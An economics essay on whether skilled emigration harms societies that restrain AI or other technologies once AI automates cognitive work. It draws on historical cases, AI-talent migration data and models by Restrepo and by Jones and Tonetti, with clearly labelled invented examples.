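# Whether talent flight still matters once cognitive work is automated

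## How losing skilled people has weakened societies that hold back

Talent flight, or brain drain, is the lasting departure of skilled people from a place. People have long cited it as an argument against giving up a technology. When a country closes down a line of research, some of the people who know how to do it can move to a country that allows it. If they do, the first country unintentionally loses them as well as the technology it chose to give up.

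The argument rests on the assumption that cognitive work (research, design, law, diagnosis, programming) needs people. AI already does some of that work, though how much it can do without an expert's help is still in dispute. Several AI companies are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. If they get there, or most of the way, a country that has lost its chemists might manage without them, or it might be losing something else. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how the loss of skilled people affects a society and what "holding back" covers.

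### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint here means a society's decision to go without or limit a technology it could develop or use. A restraining society is a country, region or community that does this while others do not.

A society can hold back from building advanced AI by training no frontier models of its own, or by capping the computing power anyone may use to train one. Its hospitals and law firms can still use foreign models, so the people with a reason to leave are AI researchers and engineers, a small group.

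When a society refuses to use AI, or keeps it out of particular professions, people whose pay or ambitions depend on AI tools, such as programmers and radiologists, have a reason to leave. The society also cannot use AI to do their work after they leave.

A society can also give up a dangerous technology other than AI, such as experiments that make viruses spread more easily, and still use AI as freely as anyone. It then loses virologists, but AI may be able to supply much of what they knew. Since the society doesn't want AI to carry out the forbidden experiments either, what it misses is the related work the virologists did, which included developing vaccines and diagnostics, spotting outbreaks early and inspecting other people's laboratories.

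These cases are easy to confuse. "We can always use foreign models" is an answer, maybe a good one, to worries about a ban on building AI, but it doesn't address worries about a ban on using it.

### What those who stay lose

The losses in output and tax when skilled people emigrate are smaller than they look. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an engineer produces work worth $200,000 a year and earns $150,000, of which she pays $50,000 in tax. When she emigrates, national output falls by $200,000, but $100,000 of that was her own after-tax income, which is not a loss to those who stay. They lose the $50,000 in tax, less the cost of any public services she would have used, and the $50,000 of output above her pay, at least until her employer replaces her. They also lose what the state spent on her education. These losses should therefore be greatest in countries with high taxes and free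 universities.

Experts also train other people and make their colleagues better, so losing them can lead to further losses. William Kerr's *Global Talent and Economic Success* (2025) describes how skilled people cluster, which raises productivity and draws in more skilled people. Six American technology centres, out of more than 300 metropolitan areas, raised their share of US patents from 11.3 percent in 1975–79 to 34.2 percent in 2015–19. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), on AI in developing countries, describes the same loop in AI. A deep pool of specialists attracts firms and venture capital, which pay for more research and start-ups, which attract more specialists. People in such places also share tacit knowledge, which they pick up by working next to each other and never write down. Presumably the loop also runs in reverse, with the loss of a few good people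 giving others slightly less reason to stay.

Emigrants also carry know-how to rivals, which can defeat the purpose of a society's restraint. If a society gives up a technology because it is dangerous, and its experts build it abroad, the world gets the technology about as soon as it would have anyway, possibly from people who take less care. The standard example of emigrants carrying know-how is the physicists whom fascism drove out of Europe in the 1930s and who helped build the American atomic bomb, though in that case the moral positions were reversed.

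The same worry applies to AI. In December 2025 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, asked whether the United States was training the people who would build its main rival's AI. From a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they tracked the 100 Chinese researchers who had been working at American institutions. By 2025, as KrASIA reported, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere. Ten is a small number over six years, but a few people can be enough to carry a method to another country. The count also leaves out researchers who never left China. Researchers at the Hoover Institution and Stanford, whose work Hsiao (2026) reported in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, argue that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never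 trained, worked or published abroad, in addition to those it wins back.

Finally, a society that loses its experts may lose the ability to judge and govern the technology it has limited. The people who can write the rules, inspect the laboratories, tell a real breach from a false alarm, and negotiate with the countries that went ahead are mostly people who could also build the technology. Those who leave are probably the ones who most wanted to work on it, so the debate at home loses the best-informed critics of the limits, and the limits become harder to revise whether or not they were wise. These losses are hard to measure, which may be why they get less attention than patents and tax receipts, though they could matter more for restraint.

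### What emigrants give back

Skilled people migrate much more than others. By Kerr's figures, 5.4 percent of workers with a college education live outside their home countries, against 1.8 percent of high school graduates. Compared with college-educated workers, inventors migrate at twice the rate and Nobel Prize winners at six times the rate, or roughly one laureate in three. Still, economists do not treat every departure as a loss to the country of origin, and some countries gain.

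Emigrants can still benefit the country they left. The money they send home, known as remittances, exceeds foreign aid in many poor countries. Some emigrants return with skills and contacts they could not have acquired at home, and others stay abroad but trade with, invest in or collaborate with their home country.

When a degree makes it easier to emigrate, more young people will study for one, and many of them will stay. If a share *e* of each generation trains as experts and each expert emigrates with probability *p*, the share that becomes expert and stays is *e*(1 − *p*). Emigration leaves the country with more experts if *e* rises enough to offset the departures. Starting from *e* = 20 percent with closed borders, a 10 percent chance of leaving increases the number of experts if it pushes *e* above 22.2 percent, which seems achievable. If half of all experts leave, *e* has to pass 40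 percent, which is a lot to expect from the prospect of emigrating. So a gain is plausible where few people have degrees and emigration is modest, but not where emigration is heavy or where nearly everyone who could study already does.

I think remittances, returning emigrants and the schooling that people pursue in order to emigrate all help a society that practises restraint less than they help a country that is merely poor. Remittances matter little to a rich country and cannot replace an inspector. Returnees would find their field closed. A student who learns a forbidden specialty in order to emigrate, but then fails to, is not allowed to practise it at home. Emigrants who stay in touch could still be useful as advisers, since they know what the rival laboratories are doing.

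### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

It is hard to measure what people contribute to research, because good universities attract both good scientists and good equipment. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Fabian Waldinger (2016) separated the two effects by using two shocks to German science that were unrelated to how promising a department's research was. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, who made up a large part of some departments and no part of others. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and left others standing. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that lost people, departments that lost buildings and departments that lost neither, before and after the shocks.

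A 10 percent loss of scientists lowered a department's output in the short run by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments ordinarily differ. A 10 percent loss of buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. The departments that had lost buildings recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm.

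This is about the best evidence that people are harder to replace than things, but it has limits that matter for AI. The scientists did not choose to leave. A regime that dismisses its physicists is also doing other damage, although comparing departments within the same country removes the damage they all shared. A spared department could also hire from a stricken one, which would widen the gap between them without any loss to the country as a whole. The most serious limit is that the evidence comes from the 1930s, when much of science needed only a blackboard or a modest laboratory. The World Bank puts the hardware in a single AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, at more than $7 billion as of June 2025. A four-to-one ratio in favour of people, from a time of cheap equipment, is rather weak evidence about a field where equipment costs that much, and it would be weaker still if the equipment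 began to do the cognitive work.

### American stem-cell scientists after 2001

The German dismissals were not restraint, but the policy President George W. Bush announced in August 2001 on human embryonic stem cells comes closer. These cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying an embryo. The policy limited federal money to work on cell lines that already existed, but it did not limit private or state money.

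Supporters of stem cell research were not alone in predicting a brain drain. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* reported that Australians feared losing their scientists to the United States, while Singapore was luring scientists from Britain.

For *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), policy researcher Aaron Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists and a control group of biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. According to the California Stem Cell Report (2006), a blog that followed the field, he found that stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely to have received a job offer in the previous 12 months. The difference was greatest for offers from abroad, and the offers came disproportionately from countries and states with permissive rules. In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine's later surveys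 showed high mobility among stem-cell scientists in restrictive states and a strong preference for permissive ones. He also concluded that the first states to recruit would have an advantage, since all of them were seeking scientists from the same small group.

But receiving an offer or stating a preference does not mean that a scientist moved. Preferences also depended on more than policy. Permissive rules did predict which countries stem-cell scientists favoured, according to *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, yet among scientists in America, China appealed largely to members of the Chinese diaspora. Levine (2012), in *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, found that permissive American states appealed to scientists, but added the qualification "at least early in the development of the field". Relocation seems to have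 been modest. Changes in the law had a small, detectable effect on where these scientists lived, and a larger one on where the research took place.

The effect on research is clearer. Furman, Murray and Stern measured it by counting how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited early stem-cell papers and comparable papers from other fields. A shortfall that appeared only among Americans, only in stem-cell work and only after 2001 is a fair estimate of the policy's effect. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the policy. The shortfall occurred mostly in 2001–2003 and then shrank, and scientists at elite institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners had no long-term decline. *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, in The Scientist, reports a rougher comparison by Levine of 16 countries' stem-cell papers with their papers on RNA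 interference, an equally promising but uncontroversial subject. China, Britain, Israel and Singapore, all with permissive rules, published more stem-cell papers than this comparison predicted.

The loss here was real but temporary, and few people emigrated, which looks reassuring for restraint beside the German case. I would give this limited weight because the restraint was so mild. A scientist who wanted to carry on could find a private donor or move to another state, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for the purpose. Most of the people whom a national ban would have pushed abroad could stay in the country. The case is evidence that limits drive out few people when they can continue their work elsewhere in the country, but it provides little evidence about limits that leave no such option.

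### Where AI researchers go now

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the most recent count in September 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. In the 2022 edition, 46 percent of the researchers worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. In the new one, 34 percent work in the United States and 41 percent in China.

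The second set of figures comes from the World Bank, which averaged the monthly net movement of top AI authors and inventors between the end of 2011 and the end of 2024. Its data leave out China.

| Place | Carnegie Endowment: share of home-educated authors who work there, 2025 | Carnegie Endowment: net gain or loss, 2025 | World Bank: average net flow per month, 2011–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | +2,145 | +197 |
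| China | 69% (57% in 2022) | −1,729 | not covered |
| South Korea | 77% | – | −11 |
| Europe | 60% | – | Britain +20, Germany +17, France −12, Italy −17 |
| India | 10% | a loss | −200 |

The two "net" columns measure different things. Carnegie's is the number of researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, whenever they moved. According to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, China educated 5,903 of the researchers in the sample and about 4,100 work there, while the United States educated 1,369 and employs about 3,500. China therefore has both the largest share of the world's elite researchers and the largest deficit, because it trains so many. The World Bank's column measures migration over time. India's net outflow over thirteen years comes to about 31,000 people, compared with 50,460 AI authors and inventors living there in 2025.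 The outflow may have slowed since. ThePrint gives a figure of 16.9 for 2025, still the largest in the data, and if that is also monthly, it is less than a tenth of the earlier average.

South Korea has the second-highest retention in the table but also a steady net loss of researchers. Retention counts only the people who stay, so a country can keep three quarters of its own researchers and still lose more than it gains if hardly anyone arrives from abroad.

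The conference sample has gaps. The Hindustan Times notes that Ma and Yang could trace only authors who keep structured profiles of their education and jobs, and that the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, which they think distorts the picture for Europe but not for the United States or China. The sample also leaves out engineers at AI companies who do not publish, whose departure may matter most. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the earlier edition whose method Carnegie kept, counts a researcher at Tencent's American office as working in the United States, although a Chinese company owns the results.

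Hardly any of these people are leaving to escape restraint on AI. Korea is losing researchers while its government plans to invest 100 trillion won, about $70 billion, in AI, and the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI ambitions face talent exodus* blames pay by seniority and bureaucratic research policy. The figures show how readily such people move for ordinary reasons, and a ban would give them another reason to leave. They also show that retention depends partly on conditions in the destination country. Ma and Yang attribute the rise in Chinese retention partly to a booming job market at home and partly to tighter American visa rules. A society that holds back would keep more of its experts if its neighbours stopped admitting them, whatever its own merits.

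The Korean newspaper's editorial also claims that chips, data centres and factories cannot produce technological leadership without enough researchers to make original breakthroughs. That was a safe claim as long as only people could do research. If AI comes to do most cognitive work, it is unclear whether societies that hold back would start to lose compute, capital, sites for data centres and model access rather than skilled people. Model access means the permission and practical ability to use an AI model, whoever owns it. It is also unclear whether foreign AI could replace the people who left. The World Bank advises most countries to adopt and adapt AI that others have built, which costs far less than building it, but warns in the same chapter that geopolitics or a supplier's commercial decisions could cut off that access.

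## The view that an expert becomes worth only the computing that replaces them

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the American economist Tyler Cowen predicted that immigration would become a less important policy issue. His Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted as *How AI Will Make Land More Valuable* (2023), applies the textbook principle that when one input to production becomes plentiful, the others become relatively scarce and so more valuable. Because AI makes intelligence plentiful, he argued, land, electricity and capital should gain value, and a country should gain less than it used to from importing clever people. GPT-4 was already passing bar exams and medical qualifying exams, and Cowen expected the United States to add "the equivalent of many millions of intelligent minds (albeit not bodies)" to its labour force before long.

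Cowen still wanted to roughly triple immigration to America, as he long had, but with a different mix. At the high-wage end he would give priority to AI researchers and engineers, and at the low-wage end to workers such as construction labourers, because someone has to turn the new ideas into projects. "We need the smart, ambitious carpenters", he added in *How will AI change other policy debates?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He favoured AI researchers because, by improving AI, they would substitute for many other skilled immigrants. He would not give the same priority to humanities professors from Europe, since Americans could ask the AI instead.

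Cowen was writing about a country that receives skilled people, but his argument also applies to the country they leave. If one more chemist adds little to the United States, her home country loses little when she leaves. His exception applies there too, so a society that gives up building AI is worse off, because the people it drives out are the ones he still thought worth competing for.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments, later put the forecast more bluntly. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI made it hard to imagine a reason for large-scale immigration. He too made an exception, for people with "a very specialized skill", according to Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026).

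The evidence so far does not support the forecast. The economist Giovanni Peri told a 2026 conference that skilled arrivals still bring the United States substantial gains in trade, entrepreneurship and innovation, according to UC Davis Global Migration Center's *How High-Skill Immigration Offers Range of Benefits for US Innovation*. Cowen himself still argues for liberal immigration in *A Conservative Case for Liberal Immigration* (2026), citing immigrants' creativity, industriousness and family values. He also expects "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect on growth to a rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, according to a keynote summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). None of this refutes the forecast, which was about a time when AI can do most of what skilled immigrants do, but for now the case for it rests on theory.

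### Restrepo's model

The theory behind this view comes from Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter that is still a preliminary draft. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His model has only one economy, so nobody emigrates in it, and its bearing on talent flight is an inference.

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks that people or computers can do. If a computer needs *α* units of compute to match what one person does in an hour, then *L* hours of labour and *Q* units of compute together produce *L* + *Q*/*α* hours' worth of that task. While no computer can do the task, *α* is infinite. AGI arrives when *α* is finite for every task, including physical ones, which computers do by controlling machines. An economy can therefore have AGI without having enough compute to automate everything. Restrepo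 also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes essential tasks, which he calls bottlenecks, from supplementary ones. Essential tasks must expand for output to keep growing, because otherwise their prices rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping a country secure. Supplementary tasks can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, and their prices remain bounded. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, design, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. So some professions that a country might worry about losing, such as judges and designers, may not be essential in this sense.

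Restrepo's main result is that compute eventually does all the essential work. Suppose that only people maintained the power grid while compute expanded everything else. The number of people is fixed, so the grid would hold back a growing economy, and the price of maintaining it would rise until diverting some compute to the job became worthwhile. With AGI, compute can always do the job at some finite cost. Restrepo argues that this is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that two trading partners gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. Full specialisation would leave one partner's output growing forever while the other's stood still, and an economy that needs both cannot run like that. Supplementary work can stay with people because nothing else depends on its growth.

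Once compute is doing part of every essential task, an hour of human work is worth the compute that it frees for other uses. People do best by specialising in whatever saves the most compute. Their contributions can then be added to the computers', and output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *E*),

where *Q* is compute, *E* is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's skills, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute yields. Supplementary work that compute has not taken over adds a further term, which does not grow with compute.

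Suppose $40,000 of computing (an invented figure) can do a patent lawyer's work for a year. No firm will pay her more than $40,000, but firms will compete for her up to that sum, because hiring her frees $40,000 of computing for something else. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, since compute is scarce and has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy. People in supplementary work earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would replace them. Labour's share of income can be at most *E*/(*Q* + *E*), so it falls towards zero as *Q* grows and *E* does not.

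### Losing half the experts

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this means for talent flight. It leaves out supplementary work, sets *A* to 1, and treats experts as the only workers. A society has 900 units of compute, and its experts are worth another 100. Half of the experts emigrate.

| Society's compute | Experts, in units of compute | Output before | Output after half the experts leave | Loss |
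|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 units, or 5% |
| 9,000 | 100 | 9,100 | 9,050 | 50 units, or about 0.55% |

The loss is 50 units either way, but it matters less to the society with more compute, which can also replace it more easily. The society with 900 units would have to divert almost 6 percent of its compute to cover the work of those who left, compared with about half a percent for the society with 9,000.

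Adding compute does not help in this way before AGI, when compute and people have to work together. Suppose output were the square root of the product of compute and the number of experts, a standard economic model of production that requires both inputs. Losing half the experts would then cut output by 29 percent, whether the society had 900 units of compute or 9,000.

The people who stay lose less than the table suggests. In Restrepo's economy, employers lose nothing when an expert emigrates, because her wage equals her whole contribution and they can replace her with compute at the same price. All 50 lost units were the emigrants' own pay. If they paid a third of it in tax, like the engineer who emigrated in the earlier example, those who stay lose about 17 units, less whatever the state would have spent on the emigrants. The lost tax is 1.7 percent of output in the society with 900 units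 of compute and 0.18 percent in the society with 9,000.

Emigrants also do less for the rival that takes them in. If a rival has 9,000 units of compute and gains experts worth 50 units, it is about half a percent better off.

### Why restraint on compute keeps experts important

All of this depends on compute growing. A society that stays at 900 units of compute while its neighbours grow to 9,000 remains in the top row of the table, and still loses 5 percent of its output when half its experts leave. Its experts stay important because it lacks the compute to replace them. Renting compute or models from abroad would loosen this limit. The society also loses far more from the limit than from emigration, since it forgoes 8,100 units of compute and loses 50 units of expertise.

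In the model, whether talent flight still matters therefore depends on the kind of restraint a society adopts. The view that it stops mattering is strongest for a society that gives up dangerous virology but uses AI freely, because its compute can grow. A society that trains no frontier models of its own but runs other people's on plenty of hardware is in nearly the same position. A cap on training compute alone would change little, but a cap on all compute would keep the society's experts important in every field.

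Losing experts does the most harm when a country refuses to use AI in their profession. In Restrepo's terms, a law that keeps AI out of radiology makes *α* infinite for reading scans, however good the technology is. If half the radiologists leave, the country loses half of its radiology, and compute elsewhere in the economy cannot replace it.

### Wages, and the reasons to leave

Restrepo also finds that total wages, and so average wages for a fixed workforce, are at least as high after AGI as before it. His proof uses a thought experiment that resembles a restraining society. He imagines putting a representative slice of the workforce in a "no-AGI zone", where it would produce and earn what it did before AGI. A competitive economy arranges its workers so that no rearrangement raises output, so the same people must produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone.

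For emigration, this means that people in a society without AI would earn on average no more than they could elsewhere, and probably less. Some experts would still earn more by staying. Where the law bars AI, a radiologist earns a premium because her skills are scarce, but abroad she earns only what it costs a computer to read the scans. A society that refuses AI might therefore keep some of the professionals whose pay AI would otherwise lower, and lose the people whose skills AI makes more productive.

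In the model, experts also have less reason to move between societies that have both automated their essential work. An expert's wage depends on *A* and on the compute needed to replicate the skill, not on how much compute the society has. If *A* is the same in both places, an engineer would earn as much in the society with 900 units as in the one with 9,000. This assumes both have the same technology, and a society that restrains itself may well fall behind.

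The result on average wages is the shakiest part of the argument. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if output also depends on other finite resources, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of these resources. In *Discussion*, their published comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today already live with partial automation and may not gain from the move to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Workers also might not receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI gain enough political power.

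Restrepo's result also doesn't settle much about wages at any particular date. On the podcast Empiricrafting, two hosts who discussed the chapter differed on whether real wages would be higher a century after AGI. One raised their estimate of the chance from 70 to 71 percent, and the other stayed agnostic because it would depend on the transition.

Talent flight depends less on average pay than on differences in pay between people. Total wages could rise even as the pay of surgeons or programmers falls sharply. If their pay falls to the cost of the compute that replaces them, the countries that now recruit them will have less reason to do so.

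### What happens to spillovers

The calculation so far counts only what experts produce themselves, not the spillovers to the people around them that Kerr and others describe. If these spillovers survived automation, the 50 units would understate the loss, perhaps by a lot.

Restrepo's treatment of science suggests why they should fade. In the standard growth models he builds on, the level of technology depends on the number of people available to do research, because ideas come from human brains. Once compute can do every essential scientific task, the level of technology depends on the sum of the compute devoted to science and the compute-equivalent of the economy's scientists, raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances.

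Losing scientists has a larger effect because ideas magnify the loss, but the loss still shrinks as compute grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society gives 900 units of compute to science, that its scientists are together worth 100 units, and that *β* is 0.5, so that the exponent is 2. Losing half the scientists lowers its technology in the long run by almost 10 percent, twice the loss in the production example. With 9,000 units of compute for science, the loss is about 1.1 percent. A society that also benefits from ideas published abroad would lose less.

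Restrepo does not model how colleagues learn from one another, so extending his result to that learning takes a further step. A young chemist gains from a senior colleague because he knows things she doesn't. If an AI can give her equally good answers, she loses little when he emigrates. The AI can also advise a thousand other chemists at once for the cost of the compute, wherever they live. Teaching should also matter less, since a country that needs fewer chemists loses less when it has fewer people to train them.

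This step in the argument is weakest where colleagues pass on something other than answers, such as tacit knowledge or judgement about which problems are worth working on. If AI produces the ideas itself, it must already have acquired most of this, but if it only helps people produce them, the spillovers between those people remain and may even grow as each person gets more done.

The same reasoning makes Cowen's exception for AI researchers temporary. Their work has unusually large spillovers because a better model improves work in every field. But AI research is also scientific work, and once compute can do it, an AI researcher is worth only as much as the compute that replaces her.

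### How far away this economy is

Restrepo's own figures suggest that people still account for nearly all of the combined computing capacity of brains and computers. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ flops (operations per second) and a single human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers are therefore equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while eight billion people have roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ flops, at least 80,000 times as much as the computers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ flops as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers already have a thousand times humanity's capacity.

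The comparison is crude. The estimate of computing capacity dates from early 2023, and there are many more chips now. The model also depends on how much compute an AI needs to do a job, which for drafting a contract may be far less than a brain uses. Even so, today's society is still some way from the example's nine units of compute for every unit of expertise.

Compute may not keep growing fast enough for this to happen. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–18. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have done, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But algorithms eventually reach limits too, and without either kind of progress each increase in compute costs proportionally more. People can also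 remain cheaper than machines for a long time. One analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do found that employing people would remain economical for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute levels off, experts keep a fixed share of output everywhere, including in societies that imposed no restraints.

Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo assumes more automation than his conclusion needs. Output could grow without limit if AI did enough tasks to sustain the growth, even if it did not do all of them. This makes the conclusion easier to reach, but *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that it fails if one essential physical task stays with people, in which case labour keeps a positive share of income.

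How quickly experts lose their importance depends on what holds automation back. If a shortage of compute holds it back, Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually, and the importance of any one group of experts should fade gradually too. If missing algorithms hold it back, there is already enough compute, and AI takes over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Skilled people whose last task AI cannot yet do then earn more than their compute-equivalent, because nobody can get that work done any other way. Electricians may be an early example. Data-centre projects pay construction workers about 32 percent more than other building sites do, according to figures that Lichtenberg quotes from the hiring platform Skillit. Such a premium disappears once AI can do the last task, but until then a society that loses a person with these skills loses more than their compute-equivalent.

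## The view that experts matter more until the last essential task is automated

In Restrepo's model, an expert ends up worth only the compute needed to replace her, because compute eventually does part of every essential task. If AI still cannot do one essential task, output depends on the people who can, and a society that loses them loses a larger share of its output than it would have before AI existed.

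Economists call tasks complements when more of one cannot make up for too little of another. An operation needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist and sterile instruments, so a hospital without an anaesthetist gains nothing by buying more instruments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of a task rises by 1 percent relative to another, and people respond by using 2 percent less of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5 percent less, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, enough of one task can make up for the complete absence of another, but when it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output, however abundant the rest become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks of this kind weak links.

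### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

Suppose an economy consists of ten equally weighted tasks, and its output is their harmonic mean:

*Y* = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀),

where each *x* is the amount of one task that gets done. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, the value that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also uses for its example of low substitution. At the start, experts do one unit of every task, so output is 10/10, or 1. If half the experts on one task emigrate, its *x* falls to 0.5 and its reciprocal rises to 2. Output becomes 10/11, a loss of about 9 percent.

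If AI does the other nine tasks without limit, the reciprocals of their outputs shrink to zero, and total output is ten times whatever the experts on the last task produce. That is 10 with all of those experts at work and 5 with half of them gone.

| Tasks that only people can do | Output | Output after half the experts on one of those tasks leave | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 9% |
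| 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | grows with compute | grows with compute | about nil |

With *n* tasks left to people, the loss is 1/(*n* + 1). It grows as AI takes over more tasks, then falls sharply when AI takes over the last one. If AI adds 99 units to the one unit that experts produce on the tenth task, losing half the experts reduces that task's output from 100 units to 99.5.

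Once only one task is left, losing half its experts halves output at any elasticity below 1, not just at 0.5. The loss before automation does vary, from about 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 to about 8 percent at 0.7. The society's gain from automating the other nine tasks varies much more, with output rising less than threefold at 0.3 and more than two hundredfold at 0.7. At exactly 1, as in the square-root economy described earlier, losing half the experts reduces output by the same share however much compute there is. So the claim that experts matter *more* as AI advances holds only if the elasticity is below 1.

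A society whose output falls from 10 to 5 is still five times as rich as it was before AI, so its loss is relative to the societies that kept their people. AI is also unlikely to do the other nine tasks without limit. If it instead makes people ten times as productive at them, output is 5.3, and losing half the last experts cuts it by 34 percent rather than half.

As in the earlier examples, much of the loss is the emigrants' own pay. But when people still do only one task and the others cost almost nothing, the experts in that task earn the entire output of 10, and everyone else, whose work AI now does, depends on taxing them. If the experts pay a third of their income in tax, the emigration cuts tax revenue from 3.3 to 1.7.

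The example depends most on the assumption that the people who used to do the other nine tasks cannot be retrained to do the tenth. If they could all learn it, ten units of labour would be doing the last task instead of one, and losing half a unit would reduce output by 5 percent, less than before AI. So experts matter more only if the last task is both essential and hard to learn. If anyone can learn it in a few months, the society still needs people to do it, but they don't need to be experts.

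### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a survey of earlier estimates that finds an elasticity of about 0.3 and newer work that finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms replace labour partly by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of American business income that pays for information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

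With an elasticity this low, even unlimited automation of a large part of the economy raises GDP surprisingly little. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did everything software now does, without limit, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If it did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, because the other two thirds would limit the gain. In that economy, losing cognitive experts would do almost no economic harm, and the people worth keeping would be those working in the other two thirds. So the argument applies only to experts whose work AI cannot yet do, and that group can change from year to year.

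In their projections, the split of income between capital and labor also depends on whether the last task is automated. If AI and robots can eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent, as in Restrepo's model. If a small fraction of tasks can never be automated, capital's share falls to zero and the people doing those tasks receive all the income, as in the ten-task example. The two paths look almost the same for decades, so a government could not tell from growth figures which one it was on.

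These projections extrapolate from the past. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". The elasticity also comes from an economy in which machines were tools. An AI that can reorganise work around a shortage might make tasks more replaceable than they have been.

### Physical limits

In the saturation argument, the physical world holds AI back. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector. Intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, but once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing. For example, a better controller can raise a car factory's output only until the machinery reaches its mechanical limits, and better lesson plans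 still need a teacher in a classroom.

Both sectors use capital and labour, and their outputs combine with an elasticity of 0.6. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical work. In the baseline simulation, which holds the amount of AI and machinery fixed, wages rise and then fall as more people crowd into the physical sector. If the amount of AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off.

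The elasticity of 0.6 is taken from the replacement of labour by capital in American manufacturing, because nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work. If the true value were above 1, intelligence would not saturate at all. Some of the evidence for saturation is also dated. Kording and Marinescu cite studies of workplace chatbots in 2024 that found time savings of a few percent, but these provide little evidence about AI that carries out long projects by itself.

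The implications of saturation for talent flight are less clear than they first appear, because Kording and Marinescu assume that workers move freely between the sectors. Once AI has taken over the intelligence tasks, losing a lawyer to emigration has the same effect on output as losing any other worker. With their baseline figures, unlimited AI and a fixed stock of machinery, losing a tenth of the workforce would lower output by slightly under 4 percent, whichever tenth left. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about losing population, and about having too few machines, but not about losing talent.

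This view becomes an argument about talent when physical work requires rare skill. Kording and Marinescu count surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical because someone has to do them in person. A lawyer who loses research work to AI cannot become a surgeon in a year. They acknowledge that moving between jobs is hard in practice and that their model leaves this out. Including it would strengthen the case for keeping surgeons but do little for the case for keeping programmers.

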